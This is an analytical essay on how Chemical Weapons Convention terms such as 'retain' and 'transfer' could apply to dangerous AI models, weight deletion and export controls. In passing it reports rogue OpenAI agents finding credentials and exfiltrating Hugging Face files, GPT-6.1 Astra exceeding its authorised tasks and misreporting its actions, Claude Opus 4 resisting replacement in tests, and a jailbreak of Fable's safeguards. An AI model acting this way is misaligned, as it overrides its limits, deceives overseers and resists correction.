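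Nobody ran the same test with 100 agents or with ten, so nobody knows how many the attack required. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the way in came from one agent, which found some login details and devised a method of getting files out of Hugging Face's servers. Within hours, hundreds of other agents were using that method. A smaller group might have got as far if it had included that agent. METR also had to rely on AI agents, which it describes as often unreliable, to read most of the records.

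If each loaded copy could run 50 agents, as in the example above, 1,200 agents would need 24 copies and 384 H100s, which is 24 times the MIRI limit. OpenAI has not published the size of the models involved, so the true number of chips could be very different. A rogue group could also try to stay within the law by running 50 agents on each of 24 small clusters in different cities. Agents that only pass notes to one another need very little bandwidth, so the draft's test for fast links would not treat the clusters as one, though its wording about chips networked to perform workloads together might. Scher and colleagues wrote these rules to stop people from splitting up a training run, which is much harder than splitting up a team of agents.

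Speed was as much of a problem as scale. The agents began their main message board on the evening of 8 July and attacked Hugging Face less than three days later, on 11 July. By Forlini's account, OpenAI had an internal alert on 19 July and found evidence the next day that its own agents were responsible. An inspectorate working to IAEA standards would have to detect a breach before the offender could exploit it, but OpenAI had all the records and still found the evidence nine days after the attack.

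OpenAI had also chosen how many agents to launch, so an inspector who checked only the number would have found what the company expected. Similarly, a chlorine plant that sells part of its output to a weapons programme may have produced exactly the amount it declared. The number of agents determined how much could go wrong, but an inspector would have had to examine the agents' messages and actions to detect a problem.

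### Harms that need scale and harms that need one success

For some harms, the missing significant quantity may be a number of chips, or of the instances they can run. Defrauding a million people through individual conversations takes a great many tokens, as does attacking thousands of companies at once or having AI systems do the research of a large laboratory. Barnett notes that developers can also make a model more capable by running it for longer on each problem. If reaching dangerous capabilities this way needs a lot of computation, it may be possible only on large clusters that governments already monitor. A limit on unmonitored chips would then work much like the Convention's tonne. A holder below the limit could still do some harm, but not on the scale that worried the drafters.

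Other harms require only one success. For example, 50 running instances are more than enough to write one workable plan for a poison. No quantity separates dangerous holders from harmless ones in this case, because even the smallest possible holding is enough.

The two kinds overlap when a success is possible but unlikely. Suppose a model has a one in a thousand chance of finding a serious flaw in a hospital's software on each attempt, and each attempt takes an hour. It would need about 2,300 attempts for a 90 per cent chance of at least one success. The government with 312,500 instances could make them all in the first hour, while the one with 50 would need about two days. A cap on chips therefore delays the attack by about two days, which helps the hospital only if somebody is looking for the attack during that time.

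This calculation assumes that the attempts are independent, but copies of one model often fail for the same reason, so many extra attempts could be wasted. It also assumes that the model can check whether an attempt succeeded. A program can run thousands of tests a day to see whether attack code works, but checking a recipe for a nerve agent takes a chemist, a laboratory and some of the ingredients, so most of the extra answers from a larger cluster would go untested. A chip limit is therefore more useful against cyberattacks that need many attempts than against help with chemical weapons, the danger that the Convention's list of prohibited acts was written to prevent.

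Stored cyberattacks come close to a "stockpile" in the ordinary sense. A government could run a model for a month, have it find flaws in widely used software, and store the working attacks for a future war. The reserve would grow with each different attack, though not with extra copies of the same one, and shrink as software companies repaired the flaws, much as old nerve agent decomposes in its shells. Epoch AI's estimate of roughly $1,000 for each working attack on Firefox suggests that a large reserve need not be expensive, although those attacks relied on published security fixes, and attacks on undiscovered flaws would probably cost more. Because each attack is only a file, an inspector would have no better way of finding the reserve than of finding the model that produced it. A law against keeping such a reserve would depend on informants, leaks and the traces that the attacks leave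 when used.

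## Retain

A state may have finished developing, producing and acquiring chemical weapons before it joins the Chemical Weapons Convention. Treaties do not normally apply to acts completed before they took effect, so without the ban on retaining weapons, a state that filled its depots in the 1960s could have joined, made nothing new, and kept every shell. Keeping a weapon is a continuing act, so a member state breaches the ban by having the weapon today, however and whenever it got it.

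The Convention bans states from retaining chemical weapons but gives them time to destroy those they already have. Without that time, a state with one old shell would be in breach on the day it joined. Article I(2) requires each state to destroy its weapons "in accordance with the provisions of this Convention". Those provisions required states to begin within two years of joining and to finish within ten years of the treaty taking effect, with a possible extension to April 2012. Russia and the United States, which had the largest stocks, both missed even the later date. Safely burning or neutralising thousands of tonnes of nerve agent is slow. Deleting a model file takes seconds, so an AI treaty would need to allow time mainly for finding the copies.

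### Ownership, possession and place

*Article I*, in the Federation of American Scientists' copy of the text, requires a state to destroy chemical weapons that it "owns or possesses" or that are in any place under its jurisdiction or control.

Suppose a laboratory in Norway trains a dangerous model, and a Canadian company buys it and keeps the weights in a data centre in Singapore. If the Convention's wording applied to the weights, the three countries' duties would depend on whether the owner was a company or a government.

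| Country | The company owns the weights | The Canadian government owns the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Norway (trained there) | No duty to destroy, unless a copy is still there | The same |
| Canada (owner's country) | No duty to destroy, but a duty under Article VII to forbid the company to keep them | Duty to destroy, as owner |
| Singapore (stored there) | Duty to destroy, because the weights are on its territory | The same |

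A state can possess a weapon that belongs to somebody else. If a Norwegian ministry borrowed the model for testing and ran it on a server in Iceland, Norway would possess a copy that it did not own and that was outside its territory. Iceland would also have a duty.

Norway has no duty merely because the model was made there. A weapon's origin matters under the Convention only in Article I(3), which obliges a state to destroy the weapons it abandoned on another state's territory, and a company that rents storage in Singapore has not abandoned anything. This leaves a gap for AI, because the laboratory that trained a model is the most likely place to find leftover copies, and its staff are the most likely people to know where the others went.

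Singapore has the clearest duty but probably the least information. A government usually knows about an arms depot on its soil, but a data centre operator often can't read its customers' encrypted files. Storage services may also automatically keep copies in several countries or split a file into fragments across many disks. The Convention's rule that the parts of a weapon count "together or separately" could cover the fragments. But if Singapore deletes its copy and a duplicate survives in Ireland, the owner still has a complete copy.

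### What counts as the model

A law that orders a developer to delete a model has to specify which files to delete. Chips and connections fail often during a large training run, so the training program regularly saves its progress in a checkpoint and restarts from the latest one after a failure. A developer may finish with dozens of checkpoints. The early ones can do little, but the last few are almost as capable as the finished model.

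Someone who keeps a late checkpoint can finish training the model with little compute. If a forbidden model took 10²⁴ FLOP to train and its developer keeps a checkpoint from 95 per cent of the way through, the remaining training takes 5×10²² FLOP. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that the MIRI draft treaty allows outside a monitored facility, could do this in about 36 days at their rated speed if the model fit in their memory during training. The draft would require the developer to report the run, but a developer who had hidden the checkpoint would be unlikely to do so.

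A checkpoint saved during training resembles a precursor, which the Convention treats as a weapon unless its holder has a permitted purpose for it. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training, usually called the base model, deserves the most attention because it has most of the final model's knowledge and none of the refusals that post-training adds. A developer that deleted the released model but kept the base model would still have the version that is easier to misuse.

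A company may retain a model that its managers believe they have deleted, because companies automatically copy files to other sites and some make their backups impossible to erase for a fixed period to protect against ransomware. Smallpox has been retained unknowingly too. In 2014, staff clearing out a laboratory storeroom near Washington found vials of the virus that had been there since about the 1950s, although only two laboratories in the world were supposed to have any. A criminal law on retaining weights would need to excuse people who did not know about a copy, as British possession offences do for some material.

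Models made from a forbidden model are harder to classify. A compressed version is the same model in another form. A fine-tuned version has slightly different weights and most of the same abilities. A distilled model contains none of the original's weights, so "develop" describes the offence better than "retain". Barnett's definition of a "catastrophically dangerous" model includes one that somebody could modify into a dangerous one. That covers the base model and the late checkpoints, but a court would have to decide how much modification counts, because enough further training can make almost any model dangerous.

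A developer might also offer to train the dangerous ability out of a model and keep the rest. The Convention's verification annex defines destruction as an "essentially irreversible" conversion of the chemicals, so the training would have to remove the ability for good. Fine-tuning may bring a suppressed ability back, and according to Barnett and colleagues, no working prototype exists of a model that can't be fine-tuned to gain new dangerous abilities. For now, only deletion would meet the Convention's standard.

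### Proving that a file is gone

"Retain" applies to AI models better than "produce" or "stockpile" does, because once the law defines which files it covers, a developer either has one or does not. Proving that a developer has none is much harder, and Barnett calls the verifiable deletion of weights an unsolved problem.

Software is easy to copy, and ordinary training leaves behind copies and checkpoints, so there is no single original to destroy. Even complete and tamper-proof records of the training run might not show whether anyone has kept a copy, because somebody could extract the weights from the hardware without leaving an entry in the records. Barnett points out that the developer could do this far more easily than an outside thief. The weights may also have leaked before monitoring began.

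Even a government that had deleted every copy might be unable to convince its rivals, who would then have a reason to keep their own. Barnett concludes that training a catastrophically dangerous model should at least lead to monitoring of what its developer runs and continued surveillance for leaks, and that even this may not be enough. If the developer had shared the weights with a small group, governments might stop the weights from spreading further but would struggle to confirm this. This difficulty is a large part of his case for never training such a model. It may also explain why verified deletion is not among the 35 measures that Barnett and colleagues grade for technical readiness.

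Chemical inspectors cannot prove that a state has kept nothing either. Syria joined the Convention in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which left the country or were destroyed under inspection. Inspectors later found traces of nerve agents that Syria had not declared, and international investigators concluded that its forces had used sarin in 2017. Inspectors could find those traces because chemicals contaminate the places where people handle them. A secret chemical stockpile also needs a building and guards, and some agents decompose. A hidden file of model weights contaminates nothing, and its holder can keep it for decades by occasionally copying it to a new drive.

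An inspector can prove that one particular machine holds no copy of a model. The inspector disconnects the machine from every network, fills all its storage with random data, and asks for pieces of that data back. Random data can't be compressed, so a machine that returns every piece correctly has no room left for a model. At ten gigabits per second, filling a server with 20 terabytes of storage would take about four and a half hours. The method can clear a declared data centre, given enough time, but it can't rule out a copy on a drive in someone's desk.

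Encryption could help with backups. If a developer encrypts every stored copy with one key, destroying the key makes them all useless, including any that people have forgotten. Other states would still have to believe that nobody had copied the key, which is far smaller than the weights.

The remaining evidence comes from people. A large company can rarely keep a model without engineers knowing, and Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to protected channels for whistleblowers. Inside one country, prosecutors could also use subpoenas and the company's storage records. A retention ban would therefore probably work on companies with many employees and much to lose, but it would work least well against a government that had entrusted a drive containing the model to a few officials.

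### Shelved and retired models

OpenAI's handling of GPT-6.1 Astra shows how far current practice is from destruction. On 28 September 2026, the company said it had shelved the model's release, planned for October, but it did not announce that it would delete the model. As Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, the model tended during the company's own testing to act beyond the tasks it had authority to perform, and in some cases it did not accurately disclose what it had done. According to Origo's *Túl veszélyesnek bizonyult az új ChatGPT-modell, az OpenAI inkább nem adja ki* (2026), an article on a Hungarian news site, OpenAI may use the model's base for further training, which could lead to new models.

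Not releasing a model satisfies a ban on transferring or using it, but a ban on retaining it would require more. How much more depends on whether the danger comes from a tendency or a skill. Origo attributes the fault in GPT-6.1 Astra partly to an intended improvement, since OpenAI designed the model to work more independently and to persist when it met an obstacle. Different post-training might remove a tendency of that kind, in which case an order to destroy the base model would be excessive. But if the danger were a skill, such as breaking into computer networks, the base model would probably have most of it, and deleting only the shelved version would achieve little.

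OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表* (2026) describes it as the successor to GPT-6 Astra, released in September. If OpenAI trained it from the GPT-6.1 base, anyone ordering the destruction of GPT-6.1 Astra would have had to decide whether GPT-6.2 Astra, which paying customers were already using, was a new model or a retained one.

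Anthropic promised in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (4 November 2025) to preserve the weights of every model it has released to the public, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* that this went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies.

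Anthropic's promise to keep its released models makes no exception for a model that turns out to be dangerous. It covers less than a retention ban would, since it excludes checkpoints and models that the company shelves before anyone has used them much. If a government banned keeping one of the released models, Anthropic would have to break its promise. One purpose of the promise is to avoid "irreversibly closing any doors", which a duty to destroy would do deliberately.

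Anthropic retires old models because the cost of keeping models available to the public rises roughly in proportion to their number. Storing the weights is cheap, and the company calls its commitment to keep them a small first step. A retired AI model may therefore still exist and even remain in use. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but still offers it to paying subscribers, and to developers on request, according to *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*.

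Of Anthropic's reasons for keeping model weights, the hardest to reconcile with a duty to destroy them is that models may act harmfully to avoid being replaced. In fictional test scenarios, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence and took harmful actions when the scenario left it no acceptable alternative. Anthropic thinks that treating retired models more mildly may reduce this risk. A legal duty to delete would work against that, and it would apply to the models whose resistance would matter most. Because the scenarios were invented, they are weak evidence of how often models would resist in practice. A government could reduce the danger by requiring the developer to stop every running instance before telling any AI system about the deletion, since stored weights cannot act.

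Users and researchers have more ordinary reasons to object. Some users find an old model better for their work than its replacement. Researchers learn by comparing older and newer models, and they need access to GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, to find out why it misreported its actions.

### The stock and the know-how

After a state destroys its sarin, its chemists still know how to make it. Article I does not forbid them to keep their notebooks or teach chemistry. The Convention relies on the cost and visibility of rebuilding a plant to prevent a new programme.

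Deleting a model's weights leaves the developer with the knowledge of how to make the model, including the training program, the data and the engineers' experience. Mistral trained Mistral Large 4 on about 4,000 chips in two months. A developer in its position could do the same again with the same chips, and would probably need fewer after a year or two of better methods. So a ban on retaining models without a ban on developing them would cost a determined developer some money and delay it by a couple of months.

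A model's weights are the stock that a ban would target, but they also hold what the model has learned about chemistry, languages, law and everything else in its training data. A laboratory can destroy its nerve agent and keep its library, but nobody can remove only the dangerous part of a model. Deleting the weights therefore destroys everything the model has learned, including abilities that the developer may not have discovered yet.

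The library comparison can mislead. Nobody can read a recipe in a list of a trillion numbers, and a model is useless until chips run it, so in this respect it is closer to a machine than to a book. Most of what it learned came from texts that still exist, and deleting it bans no publication and takes no knowledge out of anyone's head. People do lose a quick way to get at that knowledge and apply it, which is valuable, but a government can restrict that access with less damage to freedom of thought than a ban on books would do. The objection is stronger for a small model trained on one group's experimental data, where the weights may be the only usable form of the group's findings.

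A ban on retaining a model would at least have to allow research, as the Convention allows protective work. Limiting the amount retained could not keep this exception small, so the law would have to specify who may hold the model. Several governments could share custody by encrypting the last copy and dividing the key among themselves, so that none could run the model alone.

Smallpox is a precedent for how a ban on retaining AI models might work in practice. The virus replicates, so a small sample is as good as a large one, and since the 1980s the only authorised stocks have been in one American and one Russian laboratory. Member states of the World Health Organization agreed in the 1990s that the two laboratories should destroy their stocks, but have put off the date ever since, partly because scientists want the virus for testing vaccines and drugs. Researchers who test AI systems for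 dangerous behaviour would have much the same reason to ask for one copy of a banned model.

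## Transfer

Article I(1)(a) forbids each state to "transfer, directly or indirectly, chemical weapons to anyone". Member states may not have chemical weapons, so a state that has any to transfer is normally already in breach or in the process of destroying them. A transfer ban would matter more in an AI treaty that let one laboratory keep a dangerous model for research, as two laboratories still keep the smallpox virus, because little else would stop the model from spreading.

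### What counts as handing over a weapon

The Convention does not define "transfer". The 1997 treaty banning anti-personnel mines defines it to include giving somebody title to the mines and control over them, as well as moving them across a border. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans transferring chemical weapons "directly or indirectly" to "anyone", so the ban covers shipments through a front company or an ally, and shipments to private people and armed groups as well as governments.

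Article I's ban on transfer is so broad that it hindered disarmament in 2013. Other governments wanted to destroy Syria's chemical weapons abroad because Syria was at war, but the ban has no exception for weapons that a state hands over for destruction. The United Nations Security Council therefore authorised states, in Resolution 2118, to acquire, transport, transfer and destroy Syria's weapons.

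An AI transfer ban worded like the Convention's would routinely block transfers needed for oversight. Outside testers need to examine models, and the MIRI draft treaty lets an international body ask for copies of a model during training. The ban would need an exception for named recipients, which could follow the Convention's rules on permitted chemicals. Under the Convention's verification annex, a state may send Schedule 1 chemicals only to another member state, and only for research, medical, pharmaceutical or protective purposes. Both governments must notify the OPCW at least 30 days beforehand, and the recipient may not pass the chemicals to a third state.

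Unlike the Chemical Weapons Convention, the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968 (NPT) lets some of its members keep the weapons. It defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that exploded a nuclear device before 1967, which means the United States, Russia, Britain, France and China. Article I forbids these five to transfer nuclear weapons "to any recipient whatsoever", including one another, and Article II forbids all other members to receive them. The treaty's ban on helping others make nuclear weapons covers only help to states outside the five, so the United States can lawfully help Britain with its warheads.

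An AI treaty could copy the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's division between nuclear and non-nuclear states by letting the present holders of dangerous models keep them and forbidding everyone else to receive them. Governments with strong AI companies would find that easier to accept than a ban on possession, and other governments would find it harder. India has refused for decades to join the Non-Proliferation Treaty, largely because of this division.

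The NPT also forbids the five nuclear-weapon states from transferring "control over" nuclear weapons, as well as the weapons themselves. The United States has long kept nuclear bombs at air bases in several European countries whose own pilots train to drop them. It says this is not a transfer, because American troops guard the bombs and only the American president can release them. Some other governments disagree. Both sides accept that where a bomb is stored doesn't determine who has it, and the same question arises for AI models when the user and the weights are in different countries.

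### Giving a file away and keeping it

A transfer of model weights adds a holder without removing one, and this changes what a transfer ban can rely on.

A government that gives chemical weapons to an ally has fewer left for itself, which is a reason to limit such transfers. A developer that shares a closed model's weights loses only its exclusive control of them. Companies protect that exclusivity because their income depends on it, but a government that wants a friendly state to have the model loses almost nothing by sending it.

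The recipient can pass the weights on just as easily. If one person held the weights and each holder gave a copy to one new person every month, there would be 4,096 holders after a year. The Convention bans a state that receives Schedule 1 chemicals from passing them to a third state. This ban can be enforced to some extent because the chemicals would then be missing from the recipient's accounts. A recipient of weights could break the same rule and still have the complete file.

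Nobody can undo a transfer of model weights. A supplier that learns it has sold chemicals to a weapons programme can stop further deliveries, and the programme will eventually use up what it has. A supplier that has sent weights has nothing further to withhold, except perhaps improved versions, and a recipient that agrees to return the file can keep a copy. Any conditions on the transfer therefore have to take effect before the weights are sent.

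The U.S. Department of Commerce's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) warned cloud companies that if they helped certain foreign customers train a controlled model, there was a substantial risk that the customer would export the weights "due to their digital nature". Cloud companies were supposed to ask about the customer's plans before the weights existed.

### Publishing weights as a transfer to anyone

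Publishing a model's weights lets anyone obtain a complete copy, so it seems to be the clearest case of a transfer "to anyone". American export law supports that reading. According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which licenses exports of goods and technology with both civil and military uses, has long counted offering software for download abroad as an export. A person who downloads the weights gets the same file as a private buyer would. It would be hard to defend a law that forbade a company to send weights to one foreign ministry but let it give them to all foreign ministries at once by publishing them.

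The argument that publishing a model file is not a transfer because it has no particular recipient seems weak. On this argument, the developer only makes the file available, and the person who downloads it completes the handover, an act that "acquire" already covers. But somebody who leaves a crate of grenades in a public square with a sign inviting people to help themselves has handed over grenades, even without meeting the people who take them.

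A better argument for allowing the release of weights relies on freedom to publish. The Convention forbids transferring a nerve agent but not publishing a paper about one, and American export rules exclude published material. *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog, links the exclusion for widely disseminated software to the constitutional value of free access to information. If weights are like a chemistry paper, publishing them should be lawful too. But a weights file is closer to a machine than to a paper, so the argument supports publishing a description of how to train the model more strongly than it supports publishing the weights.

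Openness also has benefits, though few people have measured them for AI models. Özcan and colleagues infer them from related fields. They cite an estimate that open-source software will add about 2.2 per cent to national output in the long run. They also cite a count of nearly 150,000 open generative-AI projects on the code-sharing site GitHub in 2024, almost twice as many as in 2023, with a surge of contributors from Asia, Africa and Latin America. Most of these benefits presumably come from models that no government would want to ban, so they are a good reason to define dangerous models narrowly but a weaker reason to exclude publication from the meaning of "transfer".

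Treating release as a transfer could also extend the offence to thousands of people who thought they were sharing a useful program. The developer uploads the file once, but the hosting site then sends out copies and users may put the file on other sites, and each of them transfers it "to anyone". However, because each download is a new transfer, a ban could still affect a model released months earlier. The developer's upload would predate the ban, but a site that kept offering the file would be in breach, and the government could order it to stop.

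The publisher may also not have known that the model was dangerous. Özcan and colleagues cite a study which found that users can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards by fine-tuning it, and that standard tests often miss the change. A criminal law would have to specify how much testing a developer must do before publishing a model, since publication can't be undone. Özcan and colleagues would let developers open a model only when credible evidence shows that they can effectively mitigate the risks, which amounts to a safety condition on transfer. They add that one company can freely publish the kind of model that another considers too dangerous to release, so the condition would have to bind every developer able to train such a model.

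### The American rule on weights

Only the United States has gone far enough in trying to control transfers of advanced models to show how the word "transfer" works in practice. The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the AI Diffusion Rule, the first US control specifically on model weights, in January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration. The rule required a licence to send abroad the weights of a closed model trained with 10²⁶ operations or more.

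The AI Diffusion Rule was written to prevent several kinds of evasion. It covered weights that a foreign company produced in its own country if the data centre there used certain American chips. It also explicitly covered fine-tuned or compressed versions, so a court would not have to decide whether modified models counted. Like the NPT, the rule sorted countries into groups. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* (2025) counts 18 countries in the most favoured tier. Companies based in those countries could receive controlled weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of countries under an American arms embargo, such as China.

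The rule exempted open-weight models. A developer therefore needed permission to send its weights to one company in Brazil but could publish them to the world without it. The exemption is defensible for models already published, because a licence for a file on a public website would control nothing. But for a model that had been trained and not yet released, it meant that publication, the most complete kind of transfer, was the only kind that needed no permission.

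On 13 May 2025, two days before most of the AI Diffusion Rule's requirements applied, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and told BIS officials not to enforce it in the meantime. As a result, few exporters had to comply in practice. Senator Elizabeth Warren asked the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, for its view of the announcement. According to the law firm Pillsbury (2026), the office concluded on 12 May 2026 that the instruction not to enforce was itself a rule, which the Commerce Department should have submitted to Congress before it could take effect. The planned rescission was not yet a final act, so the AI Diffusion Rule remained legally in force. Exporters of controlled weights were still legally required to get a licence that month, although the government had said it would not enforce the rule.

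### The letter of 12 June 2026

A month later, the same department imposed a far stricter control on two models without using the rule. It sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for particular exports. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), the department has used such letters fairly regularly for sales of semiconductors and chip-making equipment to China. The letter to Anthropic covered every foreign person in the world.

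A US export control required a licence for any export, re-export or domestic transfer of Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to a foreign person, including foreign employees in Anthropic's American offices. Mythos was the company's most capable model, and Fable was a public version with extra safeguards that sent questions about cybersecurity and biology to a different model. According to *White House lifts export control on Anthropic that froze its most advanced models* (Gold, 2026), the government acted after a trusted partner reported a way round Fable's safeguards that gave users Mythos's abilities. CNN learned that the partner was Amazon. Anthropic called the technique simple and replied that other public models had similar weaknesses.

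Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans. *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (Mayer Brown, 2026) reports that the company did this because it could not block only foreign persons at short notice, and The Next Web (2026) explains that it had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time. An order that distinguished between recipients therefore became, in practice, a ban on supplying anyone. An absolute ban like the Convention's would have been easier to apply, because the company would not have needed to know who its customers were.

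On 26 June, a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff from the requirement for Mythos 5. The partners were American organisations that run and defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5 stayed under the full requirement, so for a few days the stronger Mythos 5 was back in use while Fable 5, which had extra safeguards, was not. Restoring Mythos 5 first makes sense if the concern is who receives a model, because the government could check a short list of organisations, whereas Fable 5 was meant for the public.

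The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. In return, according to Outlook Business' *US Lifts Export Ban on Anthropic's Mythos, Fable* (2026), the company agreed to work with the government on standards for its future models and to report malicious activity. Over the same weeks, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. The government had requested this limit but did not require a licence, and OpenAI objected to the arrangement becoming permanent.

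### Why lawyers doubted that access is an export

Customers of Mythos and Fable received answers and never the weights, but the letter treated this as a "release" of the model to them.

Three published BIS opinions, dated 2009, 2011 and 2014, supported the opposite view. The bureau had advised that renting out computing power was a service, not an export, because the provider sends the customer no goods, software or technology. It took a similar view of running a program on an American server for foreign users, provided that the users couldn't download it and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. Mayer Brown reports that companies widely relied on these opinions and that the opinions were still on the bureau's website when the letter went out.

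If a company shows controlled technology to a foreign engineer in the United States, US law treats this as an export to the engineer's home country, called a "deemed export". The rule covers technology and human-readable source code but expressly excludes object code, the version of a program that machines run, even though a skilled person can sometimes recover source code from it. The Harvard Law Review essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not count as a release either, since distillation is also a laborious way to recover something the supplier never provided.

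That comparison is fair as a reading of the regulations, but if Anthropic's claims about its competitors are right, it understates how practical distillation has become.

Lawyers also questioned other parts of the letter's legal basis. The letter cited a regulation about military intelligence services in particular countries, including China and Russia, but applied it to every foreigner. The law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave the department factual grounds for concern about those services, but knows of no precedent for a worldwide requirement on that basis. The firm also points out that earlier controls covered weights or source code, whereas this one named the model itself as the controlled technology. The law defines technology as information needed to develop, produce or use some other item, and the letter did not identify that item.

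Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a theory that avoids part of the problem. In remote access, the weights stay where they are, but the answers travel to the user. If an answer contains the information needed to build a controlled item, the answer may itself be controlled technology, and the supplier has clearly released it to the user. On this theory, sending a foreign customer the design of a controlled weapon part would be an export whether an engineer or a model wrote it. But the theory applies only to individual answers, and the letter covered the models as a whole, including every harmless answer.

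American sanctions law shows that a government can regulate access if its statute is worded to allow it. The Treasury's sanctions on Russia cover the supply of some cloud-based services. These sanctions rest on a different statute from export controls, which deal with exports and releases. According to the essay, Commerce probably cannot adopt the Treasury's broader reading.

### A lawsuit, a bill and a new rule

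Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, had built its product on Fable 5. On 23 June it sued the government in a federal court in Washington and asked the judge to cancel the order. It claimed a contractual right to use the model, argued that the department had exceeded its powers under the export statute, and invoked sanctions law's protection for informational material. The government lifted the controls a week later, and *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted* (Sawicki, 2026) reported by 7 July that Legion had withdrawn its claims. The case therefore ended without a ruling on whether access is an export, and under the reported terms for lifting the controls, the government did not give up its theory that it is.

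Before the June letter, the House of Representatives had already passed a bill on the same question. The Remote Access Security Act, which passed by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, would let BIS regulate "remote access" to controlled items in addition to their export, re-export and transfer (Crowell & Moring, *House Passes Remote Access Security Act*, 2026). Critics of the letter took the addition of a new term as a sign that the existing terms did not cover remote access. The bill had not passed the Senate by mid-November, and it will lapse unless the Senate acts before the current Congress ends in January 2027.

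BIS went ahead without it and published a rule on remote access to advanced chips on 19 November 2026, effective the same day. Suppliers now need a licence to send such chips to any data centre that they know will give companies based in China, or in other countries under an American arms embargo, more than a set amount of computing power. The limit is 12 million units of total processing performance, or roughly 760 Nvidia H100s at about 15,800 units each. At their rated speed, these chips could perform 10²⁴ FLOP, the most that the MIRI draft allows in a training run, in about 15 days. They would need more than four years to reach the 10²⁶ of the AI Diffusion Rule.

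The rule extends "transfer" to chips that stay where they are. If a data centre in Malaysia buys its chips lawfully and later rents them to a Chinese company, BIS treats the change of use as a transfer within the country, which needs its permission. The rule also covers data centres that use the chips to train or supply models for restricted companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). The rule exempts computing used only for systems that recommend products or content, provided that someone reports the arrangement to BIS. This exemption resembles the Convention's permitted purposes on a smaller scale.

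Lawyers have the same doubt about the November rule as about the June letter. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had supported the bill, apparently because it thought it needed the power, and now claims much of that power through the rule, without the bill.

The November rule also formally rescinded the AI Diffusion Rule, including its control on model weights. So by the end of 2026, American law had a general licence requirement for remote access to large numbers of chips, but none aimed specifically at sending a model's weights abroad. Commerce can still write to a single company, as it did in June. In practice, some companies keep their weights private for commercial reasons, which prevents many of the transfers that a rule would restrict.

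### Weights, access or both

An AI ban could define "transfer" as only the movement of weights, or it could also include access to a running model. The arrangements developers use differ in ways other than whether weights move.

| Arrangement | What the recipient gets | Can the supplier withdraw it? | Can the recipient pass the model on? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publishing the weights | The file, for anyone who wants it | No | Yes |
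| Sending the weights to one buyer | The file | Only if the buyer deletes every copy | Yes, even if the contract forbids it |
| Running a private copy for one customer | Exclusive use of a running model | Yes | No |
| Ordinary remote access | Answers | Yes | No, but it can train another model on the answers |
| Renting out chips | Computing power for a model of its own | Yes | Not applicable |

The strongest reason to treat weights and access differently is that a company can withdraw access but cannot withdraw weights it has released. In June 2026, Anthropic received the government's letter and announced the shutdown of Fable 5 on the same day. If the company had published the model's weights, the letter would not have taken the model away from anyone. The Blaze's *America needs an artificial intelligence coalition, not an AI fortress* (2026), an opinion column in a conservative American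 outlet, argues that the case for a licence grows stronger the more a transaction hands over a lasting capability, and weaker the more it resembles ordinary use of a monitored service.

A ban that covered only the transfer of model weights would leave a large gap. A government that held a forbidden model could run it for an ally, answering every request and keeping no records, without ever sending the weights. The ally would get nearly everything it wanted from the model while the arrangement lasted. A week might be enough if the ally needed only one success, such as a workable plan for a poison. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty closes the equivalent gap by forbidding the transfer of control over nuclear weapons as well as the weapons themselves.

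Counting every kind of access as a transfer would be too broad. Each customer's question would be a transfer, and because the Convention's ban is absolute, nobody could offer the model to the public. That is the right result for a model so dangerous that only a few custodians may hold it. But for a model that is safe enough with working safeguards, it would shut down a lawful service to stop its misuse, as the June letter did for Legion.

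A ban based on the mine treaty's definition could take a workable middle course by forbidding anyone to transfer "the weights of a dangerous model, or control over a running copy of it, to anyone". Control would pass when the supplier could no longer see what the user was doing or refuse a request. An ordinary customer of a monitored service would not have control. The ally in the example would, and so might a customer whose private copy runs under encryption that hides its use from the supplier. Access without control would need separate rules, such as customer checks, and its own term, like the one in the Remote Access Security Act.

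Jailbreaks are difficult to fit into this definition. A user who bypasses a model's safeguards obtains the dangerous capability although the supplier never meant to provide it, and calling that a transfer would make the supplier responsible for the user's act. A duty to report such failures and suspend access until they are fixed would work better. It would have addressed the problem the government saw in Fable 5 without depending on anyone's nationality.

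The definition should also explicitly include publication. Otherwise, a court might decide that a transfer needs a particular recipient, and the ban would not cover publication, the only handover in the table that reaches everyone at once.

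## Use, prepare to use, assist

Article I(1)(a) covers how a state gets a chemical weapon, keeps it or passes it on. The rest of Article I(1) forbids using the weapon, preparing to use it and helping anyone else to break the rules. These prohibitions depend less on who holds the weapon, which is an advantage when the object is a file that anyone can copy.

### Using a model

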